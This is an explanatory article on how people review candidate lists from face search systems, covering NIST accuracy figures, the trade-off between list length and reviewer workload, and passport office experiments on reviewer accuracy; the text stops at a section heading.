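# Human review of face search results, and how fatigue and reward limit it

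## What does a person do after a face search returns its candidates?

Face search software takes a photograph of a person and searches a database for the people who look most like them. Police forces use it to identify people in security camera images, and passport and licensing offices use it to catch people who apply twice under different names. In many of these systems, an employee looks through the list of candidates the software returns and decides whether the person in the photograph is among them. A search can fail because the software leaves the right person off the list or because the employee sees the right person but doesn't recognize them.

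### From photograph to decision

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) describes how the Australian passport office looks for fraud of this kind. When a man applies for a passport, his application photograph becomes the *probe*, the picture of the person to be identified. The office compares it with its *gallery*, the database of photographs it already holds. The Australian gallery held more than a million images at the time, and Defense Daily reports that the US State Department compares passport and visa applicants with over 360 million stored records. If the man already holds a passport under a different name, the gallery contains another photograph of him, the *mate* of the probe, and the search is *mated*. If he is honest, the gallery has no other photograph of him, ignoring any earlier passport in his own name, and the search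 is *non-mated*.

The software converts each face into a string of numbers. Noyes and Hill explain in *Automatic recognition systems and human computer interaction in face matching* that the angle or distance between two such strings serves as a similarity score. The software scores the probe against the gallery, sorts the results and shows the top few as a *candidate list*. A candidate's *rank* is its place on that list, with rank 1 the most similar. Some systems also apply a *threshold* and show no candidate that scores below it.

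White and colleagues tested a version of the task in which the reviewer sees the applicant's photograph with eight candidates below it. The reviewer either picks one as the same person or answers that none of them is. If the reviewer picks someone, the application goes to a specialist for a closer look. Otherwise, it moves on to the next check. An adult's Australian passport lasts up to ten years, so the reviewer may be comparing photographs of the same person taken ten years apart.

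Some automated face checks are not searches in this sense. HM Passport Office's *Confirming identity checks* (2026) describes British software that compares an applicant's photograph with photographs on a watchlist and with the one on the passport record whose number the applicant gave. The comparison with the passport record is one-to-one, so it can show that the applicant is not the person on that record, but it cannot find a passport in a name the applicant never mentioned.

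### Two ways to run a search

*Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), an evaluation of commercial algorithms by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes searches by how often a person has to look at the result.

In *investigation*, the threshold is zero. The operator fixes the length of the list, and a person reviews it every time. NIST's examples are a photograph from a crime scene and a detainee without identity documents. Lists can be much longer than eight. Noyes and Hill describe a South Wales Police system that returned 200 candidates from about 45,000 custody photographs.

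In *identification*, the threshold is high. On a watchlist, for example, most people who pass the camera are not enrolled, so the usual and correct result is an empty list, and a person steps in only when a score clears the threshold. The threshold is also high at a gym door or on a cruise ship, but nearly everyone there is enrolled, so staff step in to help the few people the system fails to recognise.

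With the threshold at zero, the software always returns candidates. It sorts the whole gallery by similarity to the probe and returns the top eight photographs, whether or not the right person is among them. NIST puts the false positive rate of such a system at 100%, because a search for someone who is not enrolled still returns candidates. A low score at the top of the list does not show that the person is absent. Developers do not build these algorithms to rule people out, and a low score can come from two different faces or from a poor photograph of the same face.

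The choice of mode affects the reviewers' workload. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for passports in a day and that one of them already has a passport under another name. With a zero threshold and eight candidates per search, the reviewers get 1,000 lists with a total of 8,000 faces. With a threshold high enough that only one non-mated search in 1,000 returns any candidates, they get about one false alarm and probably the one real case.

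In NIST's trial of algorithms from 2018, on a gallery of 12 million people, the most accurate algorithm at that setting failed to report the mate in 7.9% of mated searches. Sometimes the mate ranked first but scored below the threshold. With no threshold, the two best algorithms left the mate out of the top 50 in fewer than 0.1% of mated searches. An agency that chooses investigation uses reviewers' labour to recover the missed mates, and it recovers them only if the reviewers spot them. NIST traces the low scores to poor photographs and ageing, which also make the comparison harder for people.

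Searches with similar purposes can use different modes. NIST classes the search for duplicate driving licences as identification, with a high threshold, while reviewers in the Australian passport check, which looks for much the same fraud, received a fixed list. A compromise is to set a threshold that is low but above zero, which drops the least similar candidates and shortens the lists. According to ID Tech Wire, NIST has added figures on this to its report cards for individual algorithms.

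### What can go right and wrong

A review has four possible outcomes. If the mate is on the list, the reviewer may pick it (a *correct selection*) or say that no candidate matches (a *reviewer miss*). If the mate is not on the list, the reviewer may correctly say that no candidate matches (a *correct rejection*). On either kind of list, the reviewer may instead pick somebody who is not the person in the probe (a *false selection*). A false selection is worse when the mate is on the list, because the person sought is missed and somebody else comes under suspicion.

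A correct rejection means only that none of the listed candidates is the person being searched for. If that person is in the database but the algorithm left them off the list, the search fails even though the reviewer made no mistake.

Misses and false selections harm different people. When a reviewer misses a match, a man with two identities gets his second passport, or a suspect stays unnamed, which harms the public or a later victim. The office may never learn of the mistake. Noyes and Hill point out that in police work the true identity is often unknown, so the few published reports treat the operator's own verdict as the truth. When a reviewer selects the wrong person, an honest applicant waits while somebody investigates him for fraud, or a man with no connection to a crime becomes a lead in it.

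A false match points police to the wrong person, so agencies have an obvious reason to guard against it. Under the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from Law Enforcement Organisations* (2025), at least two staff must confirm a match before the police receive the image. The guidance also tells staff to send only images they are satisfied match, to reduce the risk of sharing pictures of other people.

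Even a correct rejection takes time. NIST notes that when a search has no mate, reviewers might still examine all the candidates, "fruitlessly". In the invented passport office, 999 out of 1,000 lists contain no mate.

### Reviewers and examiners

The people who do this work have different amounts of time and training. OSAC, a US body that prepares forensic standards, names three roles in its draft *Guide for Role Based Training in Facial Comparison* (2021), which NIST still lists as under development. A *facial assessor* makes a quick comparison, for example at a border post. A *facial reviewer* generally works through the candidate lists that a search produces, and the results serve as leads or intelligence. A *facial examiner* makes a rigorous comparison, often for use in court. Examiners compare faces feature by feature, including the shape of the nostrils and ear lobes and any scars.

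Whether a second person checks the result also depends on the role. Such a check is rare in assessment, optional in review and expected in examination, according to OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Comparison* (2022).

In the Australian office, reviewers had a small amount of training, and checking candidate lists was one of a series of eligibility checks they did. Examiners spent a significant part of the day on faces, and some gave evidence in court. Job titles don't reliably show a person's training or duties. HM Passport Office uses "examiner" for staff who process applications, including the documents, and OSAC warns that its terms describe tasks rather than posts.

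The reviewer, who has less training and less time than the examiner, sees every list. The examiner sees only what the reviewer has flagged, and the Home Office's second member of staff likewise only confirms a match that somebody has already proposed. Neither of them sees a mate that the first reviewer passes over.

### Why strangers' faces are hard to match

All this matters more because comparing strangers' faces is harder than most people's experience suggests. They recognise friends and relatives in bad light, at odd angles and after years apart, but that skill does not carry over to strangers.

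*Verification of face identities from images captured on video* (Bruce, Henderson and colleagues, 1999) is the classic demonstration of how often people make errors when matching faces. Participants saw a young man's face, taken from high-quality video, together with photographs of ten young men. He was among the ten in half of these arrays. Participants had to pick him out or say that he was absent, and all the pictures stayed in view so they didn't have to rely on memory. The target picture and the photographs were taken on the same day and differed mainly in the camera. Participants still made errors on roughly 30% of the arrays, whether or not the man was present.

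In follow-up experiments, participants still made many errors when the target appeared in every array. Letting them replay a video clip of him as often as they liked helped only slightly, and differences in viewpoint or expression increased errors. Bruce and colleagues also found that participants relied mostly on the external features of the face, such as the hair, which a fraudster can change.

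In *Matching Faces to Photographs*, Megreya and Burton (2008) had students compare a live man, standing beside the screen, with ten photographs, none more than eight months old. The students picked the right photograph about 70% of the time when it was present, and wrongly picked someone on about 35% of trials when it was absent. They did no better with the live man than with a still picture of him. The errors were spread across the set of faces, not concentrated in a few very difficult ones. Even when the task was to compare a live person with a single photograph, accuracy was only about 85%.

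Megreya and Burton's explanation is that people match unfamiliar faces as pictures. Someone who knows a face has seen it vary and can discount the effects of lighting or the camera. Someone who does not know it has only two patterns to compare, and cannot easily tell whether they differ because they show different people or because the photographs were taken differently. Their earlier work supports this, since skill at matching familiar faces did not predict skill at matching unfamiliar ones. The best predictor was skill at matching upside-down faces, where ordinary expertise with faces helps little.

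These experiments used students, who had nothing at stake and saw the target in at least half of the arrays, so the 30% figure does not transfer directly to a passport office. A real list is probably harder. Its photographs may be years apart, and the software has chosen its candidates from a million or more people for their resemblance to the probe, whereas the wrong faces in the experiments belonged to whichever young men were available. Noyes and Hill observe that better algorithms can make the reviewer's task harder, because the faces on the list look more like the target and more like one another. On lists from the Australian system, both students and passport reviewers were wrong about half the time.

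### Sensitivity and criterion

Two reviewers may miss different numbers of mates because one is worse at telling faces apart or because one needs more convincing. An error rate alone does not show which, so psychologists use two measures. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person tells same-person pairs from different-person pairs. The *criterion*, written c, is how much similarity the person requires before answering "same person".

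Both come from two proportions: H, the share of same-person pairs that the reviewer accepts, and F, the share of different-person pairs that the reviewer wrongly accepts. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1, and 16% becomes about −1. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

Suppose that three reviewers each judge 100 same-person pairs and 100 different-person pairs.

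| Reviewer | Same-person pairs accepted | Different-person pairs accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84 | 16 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 69 | 31 | 1 | 0 |

Reviewers A and B have the same sensitivity, but B is stricter. B therefore misses more matches, 50 in all, and makes only 2 false acceptances where A makes 16. Reviewer C is worse than both at telling faces apart, though a manager who counted only misses would rank B last. Better training or better photographs might help C, whereas B may need only a different instruction about which error to avoid.

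The same distinction applies to one reviewer at two moments. Someone who misses more mates at four in the afternoon than at nine in the morning may have become less able to spot them, or may have grown used to answering "no match". The second explanation is plausible because the person sought is very rarely on the list in many security and forensic settings, as White and colleagues note. A reviewer there can go through hundreds of lists for which "none of these" is the right answer before reaching a similar-looking one that does contain the person. A zero-threshold search helps only if the reviewer checks that list as carefully as the others, down to its last face. An agency therefore needs to know whether a person can check every candidate with equal care.

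## How much is gained by looking further down the list?

A reviewer who looks at just the first candidate will see the mate only if the algorithm ranked it first. Looking further down the list can reveal mates ranked lower, but the reviewer has to compare more faces. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how often the mate is at rank 2, 20 or 150, which NIST has measured in public trials since 2010.

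### The algorithm miss rate

NIST writes the *algorithm miss rate* as FNIR(N, R, T), short for "false negative identification rate". N is the number of people in the gallery, R is the number of candidates the reviewer examines, and T is the threshold.

FNIR(N, R, T) = (mated searches in which the mate does not appear within the first R ranks with a score of at least T) ÷ (all mated searches)

Suppose that in 1,000 mated searches with no threshold, the mate comes first in 920, between ranks 2 and 50 in another 50, and lower in the last 30. The miss rate is then 8% if the reviewer examines only the first candidate and 3% if the reviewer examines the first 50. The share of mates within the first R ranks, here 92% at rank 1 and 97% at rank 50, is called the *cumulative match characteristic*, or CMC(R).

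A threshold raises the miss rate. Grother, Quinn and Phillips (2011), in *Multiple-Biometric Evaluation (MBE) 2010*, searched a gallery of 1.6 million people from police records. With no threshold, the best algorithm ranked the mate first in 92% of mated searches. With a threshold that let through one wrong candidate for every two non-mated searches, the best algorithm found 89% of mates. At one wrong candidate for every ten such searches, a different algorithm did best, finding 85%. Thresholds have caused fewer misses since then. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, found that the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5% of mates in a gallery of 12 million people when only one non-mated search in 1,000 returned any candidates.

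A larger gallery also raises the miss rate, because each additional stranger might outscore the mate. In the 2010 trial, the best algorithm's rank-1 miss rate rose from 3.1% with 10,000 people to 7.7% with 1.6 million, increasing roughly linearly with the logarithm of gallery size. By 2018 the effect was small. NEC-2, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, failed to rank the mate first in 0.26% of searches with 640,000 people and 0.31% with 12 million. NIST describes this growth as approximately a power law, aNᵇ, where N is the gallery size and b is around 0.06 for some of the more accurate algorithms. For these algorithms, doubling the gallery increases misses by about 4%.

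### What each extra candidate yields

NIST first reported the accuracy of face searches in its 2010 trial. Grother's team ran 40,000 mated searches against the largest gallery and asked for 200 candidates each time. The best algorithm submitted, also from NEC, placed the mate at rank 1 in 92% of searches, in the top 50 in 97% and in the top 200 in 97.5%.

Suppose a reviewer reads every list in full, even after finding the mate. Reading 50 candidates instead of one adds 49 faces per search, and the mate turns up in 5 more searches out of every 100. That is one extra mate per 980 additional faces. Going from 50 to 200 adds another 150 faces per search, and the mate turns up in one more search out of every 200, or one extra mate per 30,000 additional faces. The second figure is rough because the percentages are rounded and the gain is small. The true number could be anywhere from about 14,000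 to 50,000.

Most of the benefit comes early in the list. The same algorithm found 92.3% of mates by rank 1, 95.3% by rank 10 and 97.1% by rank 100. Ranks 2 to 10 therefore yielded one mate per 300 candidates, and ranks 11 to 100 only one per 5,000. Grother and colleagues found that the hit rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Making the list ten times as long therefore adds, at best, about as many mates as the previous tenfold increase did, and gives reviewers ten times as many candidates to check.

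A weaker algorithm leaves more mates for the reviewer to find below rank 1. Toshiba's 2010 entry ranked the mate first in 58% of searches and in the top 100 in 73%. Ranks 2 to 100 of its lists held one mate per 660 candidates, compared with one per about 2,100 for NEC's.

Looking further down the list gained much less in the 2018 trial than in 2010. With one recent photograph of each of 12 million people, NEC-2 missed 0.31% of mates at rank 1 and 0.25% at rank 50. The extra 49 candidates recovered 0.06% of mates, or one per 82,000 candidates. Over the trial's 154,549 mated searches, a reviewer would have compared about 7.6 million more faces to find about 93 more people. The 2018 gallery was larger and NIST considers its photographs harder, so the change since 2010 understates how much the algorithms improved.

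| Trial and algorithm | Ranks read | Extra mates per 1,000 mated searches | Candidates per extra mate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, NEC | 2–50 | 50 | 980 |
| 2010, NEC | 51–200 | 5 | 30,000 |
| 2018, Microsoft-5 | 2–50 | 3.1 | 16,000 |
| 2018, NEC-2 | 2–50 | 0.6 | 82,000 |

Microsoft-5 failed to rank 0.52% of mates first, a higher share than NEC-2, but only 0.21% fell outside its top 50. An agency would have done better with NEC-2 if its reviewers looked only at the first face, and slightly better with Microsoft-5 if they reliably looked at all 50.

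Reviewers cannot recover some of these misses. When NIST removed profile views, pictures of things other than faces and records filed under the wrong person, NEC-2's miss rate fell to 0.13% at rank 1 and from 0.25% to 0.08% at rank 50. On the cleaned data, reviewers would find one more mate for every 98,000 candidates they checked at ranks 2 to 50. Real databases also contain such records, and NIST advises adding an allowance for them to its published miss rates.

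NIST reports that reading 50 candidates instead of one cuts errors by up to half, but the number of correct matches this recovers depends on the initial miss rate. In 1,000 searches for people who are in the database, halving a miss rate of 8% recovers 40 matches, while halving a rate of 0.3% recovers one or two.

### Current results

NIST now calls the trial the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm’s consistent performance in NIST tests* covers results that NIST published in August 2025. It reports that an algorithm from the American company ROC had a rank-1 miss rate of "just below 0.001 percent" when searching border photographs against 1.6 million faces. The word "percent" is probably a mistake, since NIST's charts give miss rates as fractions, and a fraction of 0.001 is 0.1%.

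On either reading, it limits what a longer list can add. If an algorithm fails to rank the mate first in at most one of every 1,000 mated searches, a reviewer who looks further down can find at most one extra mate in those searches. The reviewer would then have to check at least 49,000 candidates at ranks 2 to 50 for each extra mate found, and more if some of the missing mates are below rank 50.

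Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark* gives NEC's 2025 error rate for mugshots in a gallery of 12 million as 0.07%, the best in the world at the time. Measuring how much a reviewer gains by looking further down the list requires the same algorithm's error rates at two different ranks, so a single rate like this is not enough.

The leaders have changed since. In August 2026 the French vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every type of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people. It also reported more than 40% fewer errors on visa and border searches than its 2025 entry, though it published no miss rates. *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* (Singal, 2026) describes the gaps between vendors as narrowing. A month later, a little-known American developer, TrueSight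 Laboratories, entered near the top (Singal, 2026, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality*).

Progress on good photographs may be slowing. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Face Recognition*, ROC's chief scientist, Klare (2025), compared the ten best algorithms of the previous three years with the ten best older ones. Accuracy on mugshots had barely changed, while errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by a factor of about 1.5. Klare used NIST's one-to-one test, so the comparison is only suggestive for searches. Newer search results may not be comparable with older ones. NIST paused its testing programme until September 2025, partly to bring in new datasets, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade*.

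An agency needs the rank-1 and rank-50 miss rates for the algorithm version it has installed, measured on photographs like its own, because its yield may differ from the leading algorithm's. It can start with NIST's table of investigation results and the report card NIST publishes for each algorithm.

### How many faces the reviewer reads

The yields above assume that the reviewer reads every list to the end. In 2010, Grother and colleagues estimated workload by assuming instead that the reviewer works down from the top and stops after finding the mate or reviewing K candidates.

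This reviewer always reads the first candidate. The reviewer goes on to the second only if the mate was not first, which happens in a share 1 − CMC(1) of mated searches. The third comes up only if the mate was in neither of the first two places, a share 1 − CMC(2), and so on. The expected number of candidates is the sum:

M(K) = 1 + [1 − CMC(1)] + [1 − CMC(2)] + … + [1 − CMC(K − 1)]

For the best algorithm of 2010 and a limit of 50, M is about 3. The report's summary presents this as the number of candidates an examiner reads before finding the mate, but the average also includes searches in which the mate is not in the top 50. Over 100 mated searches, the reviewer reads about 300 faces. In 92 of the searches, the reviewer stops after one face. In 3, the mate is not in the top 50, so the reviewer reads all 50 faces without finding it, and these searches account for half of the total. The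 other 5 must take about a dozen faces each.

A long list seems to take little extra work if the reviewer stops at the mate. This reviewer reads about 2 more faces per mated search than someone who reads only the first candidate, and finds 5 more mates per 100 searches. That is about 40 faces per extra mate, compared with 980 when reading the full list.

The saving depends on there being a mate to stop at. In a non-mated search nothing tells the reviewer to stop, so a diligent one reads all K candidates. NIST's workload charts leave these searches out, because their purpose was to compare algorithms, and Grother and colleagues warn that examiners will otherwise have more to read than the charts show. They also give the complete formula, in which β is the share of searches that are mated:

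M(K) = K − β [CMC(1) + CMC(2) + … + CMC(K − 1)]

This is a weighted average of the two kinds of search, with a weight of β on the mated workload and 1 − β on K. If half of the searches are non-mated, the average is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 50, or about 26 candidates. If one search in 1,000 is mated, the average is 49.95.

| Share of searches that are mated | Average candidates read, limit of 50 | Extra candidates read per extra mate |
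|---|---|---|
| All | 3 | 40 |
| Half | 26 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 980,000 |

Better ranking does little to reduce this workload because it doesn't shorten the fruitless reading of non-mated lists. An algorithm that put every mate first would cut the mated average from 3 faces to 1, but with half of the searches non-mated, the overall average would fall by only one face, to about 25. According to NIST's 2019 report, mates that algorithms ranked lower in 2013 now come first, so reviewers can expect to read substantially fewer candidates, though only in mated searches.

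If reviewers at the invented passport office, which gets one real case a day, read 50 candidates per search instead of one, they would compare about 49,000 more faces a day. At NEC-2's 2018 miss rates, they would find one more fraudster about every 1,700 days. Those rates are for mugshots rather than passport photographs, and a fraudster may try to look different, so the real interval could be much shorter. It would have to be hundreds of times shorter for the reviewers to find an extra fraudster in most weeks.

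The number of faces reviewed is also only a rough guide to cost. The model assumes that every comparison takes the same time, regardless of the candidate's rank or the size of the gallery. Grother and colleagues concede that gallery size may matter, because a very large gallery produces candidates who look more like the probe. They suggest multiplying the number of faces by time and salary, then adding the cost to society of not finding the mate. Where a reviewer should stop depends heavily on that last cost, which algorithm trials cannot measure.

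### Which mates end up far down

According to NIST, the poor photographs and ageing that lower a mate's score are also the usual reasons for a low rank. Grother, Ngan and Watson illustrate this in *State of the Art in Biometrics* with a 2004 portrait that they placed in a gallery with 12 million other people. Algorithms ranked it first, with high scores, when they searched with photographs of the same man in sunglasses, in shadow, or with his head turned 60 degrees. With a harder photograph, only one algorithm found the portrait, at rank 15, so a reviewer patient enough to look at 15 faces would have gained a match. With another, the portrait was outside the top 50, so a reviewer who looked at all 50 faces would have gained nothing.

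NIST measured ageing in 2018 by putting the earliest photograph of 3.1 million adults in a gallery and searching it with 10.3 million later ones. As the years pass, the mate's score falls and strangers begin to overtake it. These are the percentages of mates that three algorithms failed to rank first, with one of them shown again under a high threshold:

| Algorithm | Up to 2 years apart | 8 to 10 years | 14 to 18 years |
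|---|---|---|---|
| NEC-2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Microsoft-4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Idemia-4 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Microsoft-4, high threshold | 2.7 | 12.9 | 25.9 |

Ageing lowers the scores of correct matches much more than their ranks. After 14 years or more, Microsoft-4 still ranked the correct person first in over 98% of searches for people in the gallery. But it missed a quarter of the correct matches when the threshold was set so that one in 1,000 searches for people not in the gallery returned a candidate. For adults, most of the matches that a reviewer can recover after ageing has lowered their scores are therefore at the top of the list. In the 2021 update, Grother and colleagues found that for every algorithm, a gap of up to 18 years mattered considerably more than growth of the gallery to 12 million people.

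Teenagers are harder to identify. In slides by Grother, Ngan and Watson, an algorithm from Clearview AI had miss rates after ten years of 15.5% for females and 22.3% for males, evidently for people first photographed in their teens. Accuracy was best for people first photographed between 30 and 60.

For most adults, image quality affects error rates more than ageing does. Across eight leading algorithms in 2018, rank-1 miss rates were 0.3–1.1% for mugshots, 0.8–3.9% for webcam pictures taken in similar police settings, and 3.3–8.8% for press and amateur photographs, which NIST searched against other pictures of that kind. The 2021 update added photographs from ATM-style kiosks for registered travellers. Error rates for these were often above 20%, even with the more accurate algorithms, because faces were cut off by the edge of the picture or tilted sharply down.

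These figures provide the strongest argument for long lists. At a rank-1 miss rate of 5%, reviewers who read further down the list can find up to one extra mate per 980 candidates, the same yield as in 2010. A detective with a poor still from a robbery may run only a handful of searches, and failing to identify the robber may do far more harm than spending an hour on review. A passport office with well-lit portraits and thousands of honest applicants gains much less from the same amount of review.

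One compromise is to read further down the list only when the photograph is bad. Software can score image quality automatically, but in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, a poor score did not always predict a failed match (Singal, 2026, *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores*).

A mate can also rank below a relative. If the gallery includes the person's twin, NIST expects the twin at rank 1 or 2. A reviewer who stopped at a convincing first face would sometimes choose the wrong sibling, when the next candidate would have been the right one.

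All of these yields count a mate as found if it is among the faces the reviewer looks at. NIST's 2018 trial left out human error. The 2010 workload model assumes that examiners always recognise the mate and never choose anyone else, even when few searches have a mate. Grother and colleagues do mention reports of fatigue and boredom when mates are very rare. The assumption is least safe far down the list, because the mates there tend to have the oldest or poorest photographs, which people also find hard to match. Looking further down the list therefore probably recovers fewer mates than the algorithm's figures imply.

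## How accurately do people review a short list?

White and colleagues ran the first published test of how well people judge candidate lists from a working face search system, including how often they pick out the matching face when it is on the list. Written evidence to the UK Parliament gives the main result as an average error rate of 50%.

### The passport office experiments

The researchers started with photographs of passport applicants who had agreed to their use in research. They searched the passport gallery for each photograph using Cognitec's commercial software, which the Australian office also used, and kept the eight most similar faces. On half of the lists, they replaced the least similar face with a photograph from the applicant's own earlier application. They also shuffled each list so that a face's position did not reveal its similarity score. Participants did not know how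 many lists contained a mate.

In the first experiment, 36 students each judged 300 lists with no time limit. They were right on 45% of lists for adults in their forties, 41% for adolescents and young adults, and 39% for children aged 6 to 13. The children's photographs were only about six years apart, compared with almost ten for the adults, but a child's face changes much more in that time.

The second experiment compared 24 passport reviewers, 7 facial examiners and 48 untrained students and members of the public. Each judged 180 lists, with at most 18 seconds per list because the staff took the test during a working day. That is about two seconds per face, but the students in the first experiment had averaged only about ten seconds per list with no time limit.

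The reviewers checked about 60 candidate lists a day in their jobs, but did no better than untrained people who had never seen one. The reviewers were right on 48.1% of lists, the untrained people on 47.6%, and the examiners on 69.1%.

A person who answered "no match" every time without looking would have scored 50%. The reviewers weren't guessing, since someone who chose at random among the nine possible answers would have scored 11%. But the overall score combines mated and non-mated lists, so it is a poor measure of accuracy on either kind. Because half the lists were mated, overall accuracy is the average of the share of mates correctly selected (H) and the share of non-mated lists correctly rejected (1 − F). White and colleagues also report each group's average criterion, which was close to zero for all three groups. The criterion formula gives a second equation in H and F, which is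 enough to estimate the two rates separately.

| Group | Lists judged correctly | Mates correctly selected (estimate) | Non-mated lists with a false selection (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport reviewers | 48% | 49% | 53% |
| Untrained participants | 48% | 51% | 56% |
| Facial examiners | 69% | 67% | 29% |

The estimates are approximate because they treat group averages as if they described one person. They agree with the differences that White and colleagues report. Compared with the other groups, examiners selected the mate 18 percentage points more often on mated lists and made errors 25 points less often on non-mated lists.

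The examiners' advantage on mated lists came from choosing the wrong person less often, by about 20 percentage points. When the mate was on the list, they answered "no match" about as often as everybody else. White and colleagues suggest that examiners' expertise may lie in noticing differences between faces. If so, it protects innocent lookalikes better than it finds people with two identities. But with only seven examiners, the test could easily have failed to detect a modest difference in misses. Their accuracy also varied so much from person to person that the true average for such staff could plausibly be from about 55% to about 85%.

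### Experience, training and talent

The reviewers had worked at the passport office for between two months and 26 years. Length of service did not predict accuracy for either the reviewers or the examiners. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

White, Kemp and colleagues (2014), in *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching*, had already found the same pattern on simpler tasks at the Sydney passport office. In one test, students took identity cards to officers' desks, and some of the cards brought up another student's photograph on the officer's screen. The 30 officers accepted 14% of the wrong photographs and rejected 6% of the right ones. This was an easy version of the job, because the right photographs were only a few days old and the experimenter had picked each wrong one from a pool of about 17 students of the same sex.

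Two years later the researchers asked many of the same students for new photographs and paired them with older ones. Officers and a comparison group of students judged 71% of same-person pairs correctly and 89% of different-person pairs. The officers took much longer but did better in only one of the four conditions, matching a new photograph to the same person's official identity document. On the Glasgow Face Matching Test, a standard set of 40 pairs, officers averaged 79% and the general population 81%. Length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the three tests.

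White and colleagues point out that passport officers rarely learn whether a decision was right, which may explain why years of daily practice don't make them more accurate. An officer who lets an impostor through doesn't find out, and may go on believing that the task is easy because recognising friends is easy.

The kind of training matters as well. Nearly all of the officers had taken a short course that taught them to "break the face into parts" and compare each one. Nothing in the 2014 results suggests that the course helped, although the study did not compare trained officers with untrained ones doing the same job. Narrower advice has worked better. Six minutes of instruction to concentrate on the ears and on marks such as scars and moles, which examiners find most informative, has made novices about 6% more accurate at matching pairs. That is a useful gain for such short training,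 but it would not make a typical reviewer as accurate as an examiner, and a blurred photograph may show neither ears nor moles.

Specialists also outperformed the public in other tests. UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018) describes a difficult test with pairs of photographs, on which students had error rates above 30% and professional groups below 10%. *Global interlaboratory study* (2026) reports that forensic practitioners were more accurate than laypeople on pairs of faces, though not on pairs of clothing images. Neither result shows that training caused the difference. The Australian office did not formally select examiners in 2015, but people who thought they were good at comparing faces may have been more likely to stay in the role. Examiners also work alongside other specialists, discuss cases and get feedback, all of which may help.

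Selecting people who are already good looks more promising than relying on experience to improve the rest. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) reports average error rates of 10–30% on pair tests, with some people consistently near perfect and others barely above chance. Because these differences persist when people retake a test, White and colleagues recommend testing staff on simulated candidate lists before giving them the job. According to UNSW's *Face off for best ID checkers* (2021), psychologists there have updated the Glasgow test so that agencies can use it to find *super-recognisers*, people with an exceptional natural ability with faces.

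A pair test is an imperfect guide to performance at work. Among 28 Sydney officers who took both the Glasgow test and the live test, the Glasgow score predicted how well they caught impostors (a rank correlation of 0.43) but not how well they accepted genuine photographs. The live test may have been too easy on genuine photographs to reveal differences between officers. Still, an agency that wants fewer reviewer misses would be selecting staff on a score with no demonstrated link to recognising a true match. *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement* (2026) reports that some officers who excelled on tests built from real police images had failed the usual laboratory criteria for super-recognisers, so an agency that screened only with laboratory tests would have turned them away. These officers may have done better on the police images because they tried harder at something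 that resembled their job.

An office may also be able to make its existing staff more accurate at little cost. Adelaide University's *Checking it twice* (2026) reports that accuracy improved by around 8% when the same person made the same face-matching decision again, about as much as with specialist training. A passport office would have to review each list twice, though, and its lists almost never contain a mate.

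### Does human error halve the system's accuracy?

White and colleagues concluded that halving the software's benchmark score gives the accuracy of the software and its user together. In NIST's test at the time, the Cognitec software put a photo of the right person in the top eight in about 90% of searches of 1.6 million mugshots, so the combined accuracy would be about 45%.

The benchmark counts only mated searches, so the figure to multiply it by is the share of mates that reviewers select, rather than their accuracy over all lists:

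share of mated searches ending in a correct selection = (share with the mate on the list) × (share of those mates the reviewer selects)

Reviewers with the same overall accuracy can lose very different shares of the mates that the algorithm finds. If half of the lists contain a mate, a reviewer who always answers "no match" is right on half of the lists but finds nobody. A reviewer who selects every mate, but also selects a stranger on every non-mated list, is equally accurate and loses none of the algorithm's finds. Halving the algorithm's 90% is about right for the passport reviewers only because they selected 49% of the mates, which gives 44% (90% × 49%). The same calculation gives 60% for the examiners.

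Even for that software and those reviewers, 44% is probably too low. The researchers put each mate on its list by hand, whether or not the software would have returned it. Some of those mates must have been photographs that the software would have left off, and these tend to be hard for people too. They lowered the reviewers' score, although in a real search they would never have reached a reviewer. Multiplying that score by 90% to account for the mates the software misses therefore counts them twice.

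The calculation also treats picking the wrong candidate as a total failure, which it may not be in a passport office, where any selection goes to a specialist. In a Medical Xpress article (2018), White writes that the average person in the 2015 study chose the wrong person 40% of the time. If that means 40% of all lists, then in about 12 of the 52 errors per 100 lists, participants picked no one although the mate was there. Only half of the lists had a mate, so participants picked no one on about a quarter of the mated lists, picked a stranger on another quarter and picked the mate on the remaining half. A specialist who looked again at all eight faces, and not just the one picked, would therefore have a chance to catch the fraud on three-quarters of mated lists.

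The experiment used equal numbers of mated and non-mated lists, but mated lists are probably much rarer at work. White and colleagues cite an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. A reviewer who saw 60 lists a day and made false selections on 53% of them would refer about 32 honest applicants to specialists every day and find a fraudster roughly once a fortnight. Probably no office works like this. Reviewers on the job presumably demand more similarity before they pick someone, so they make fewer false selections than in the experiment and miss more mates. Based on laboratory studies with rare targets, White and colleagues also expected detection to be substantially worse at work than in their test. So the 53% is probably too high for daily work, and the 49% may be too high as well.

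Finally, the software is out of date. With good photographs, the leading algorithms now rarely leave the mate off the list, so their benchmark scores are close to 100%. Such a score is an even poorer guide to the accuracy of the whole system than 90% was. The mate's position might help reviewers today. If the mate is almost always at the top, a list shown in rank order gives reviewers a strong hint, which White and colleagues shuffled their lists to remove. But a newer algorithm fills the rest of the list with different strangers, who may be harder to tell from the person sought.

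### Do better algorithms choose more confusing strangers?

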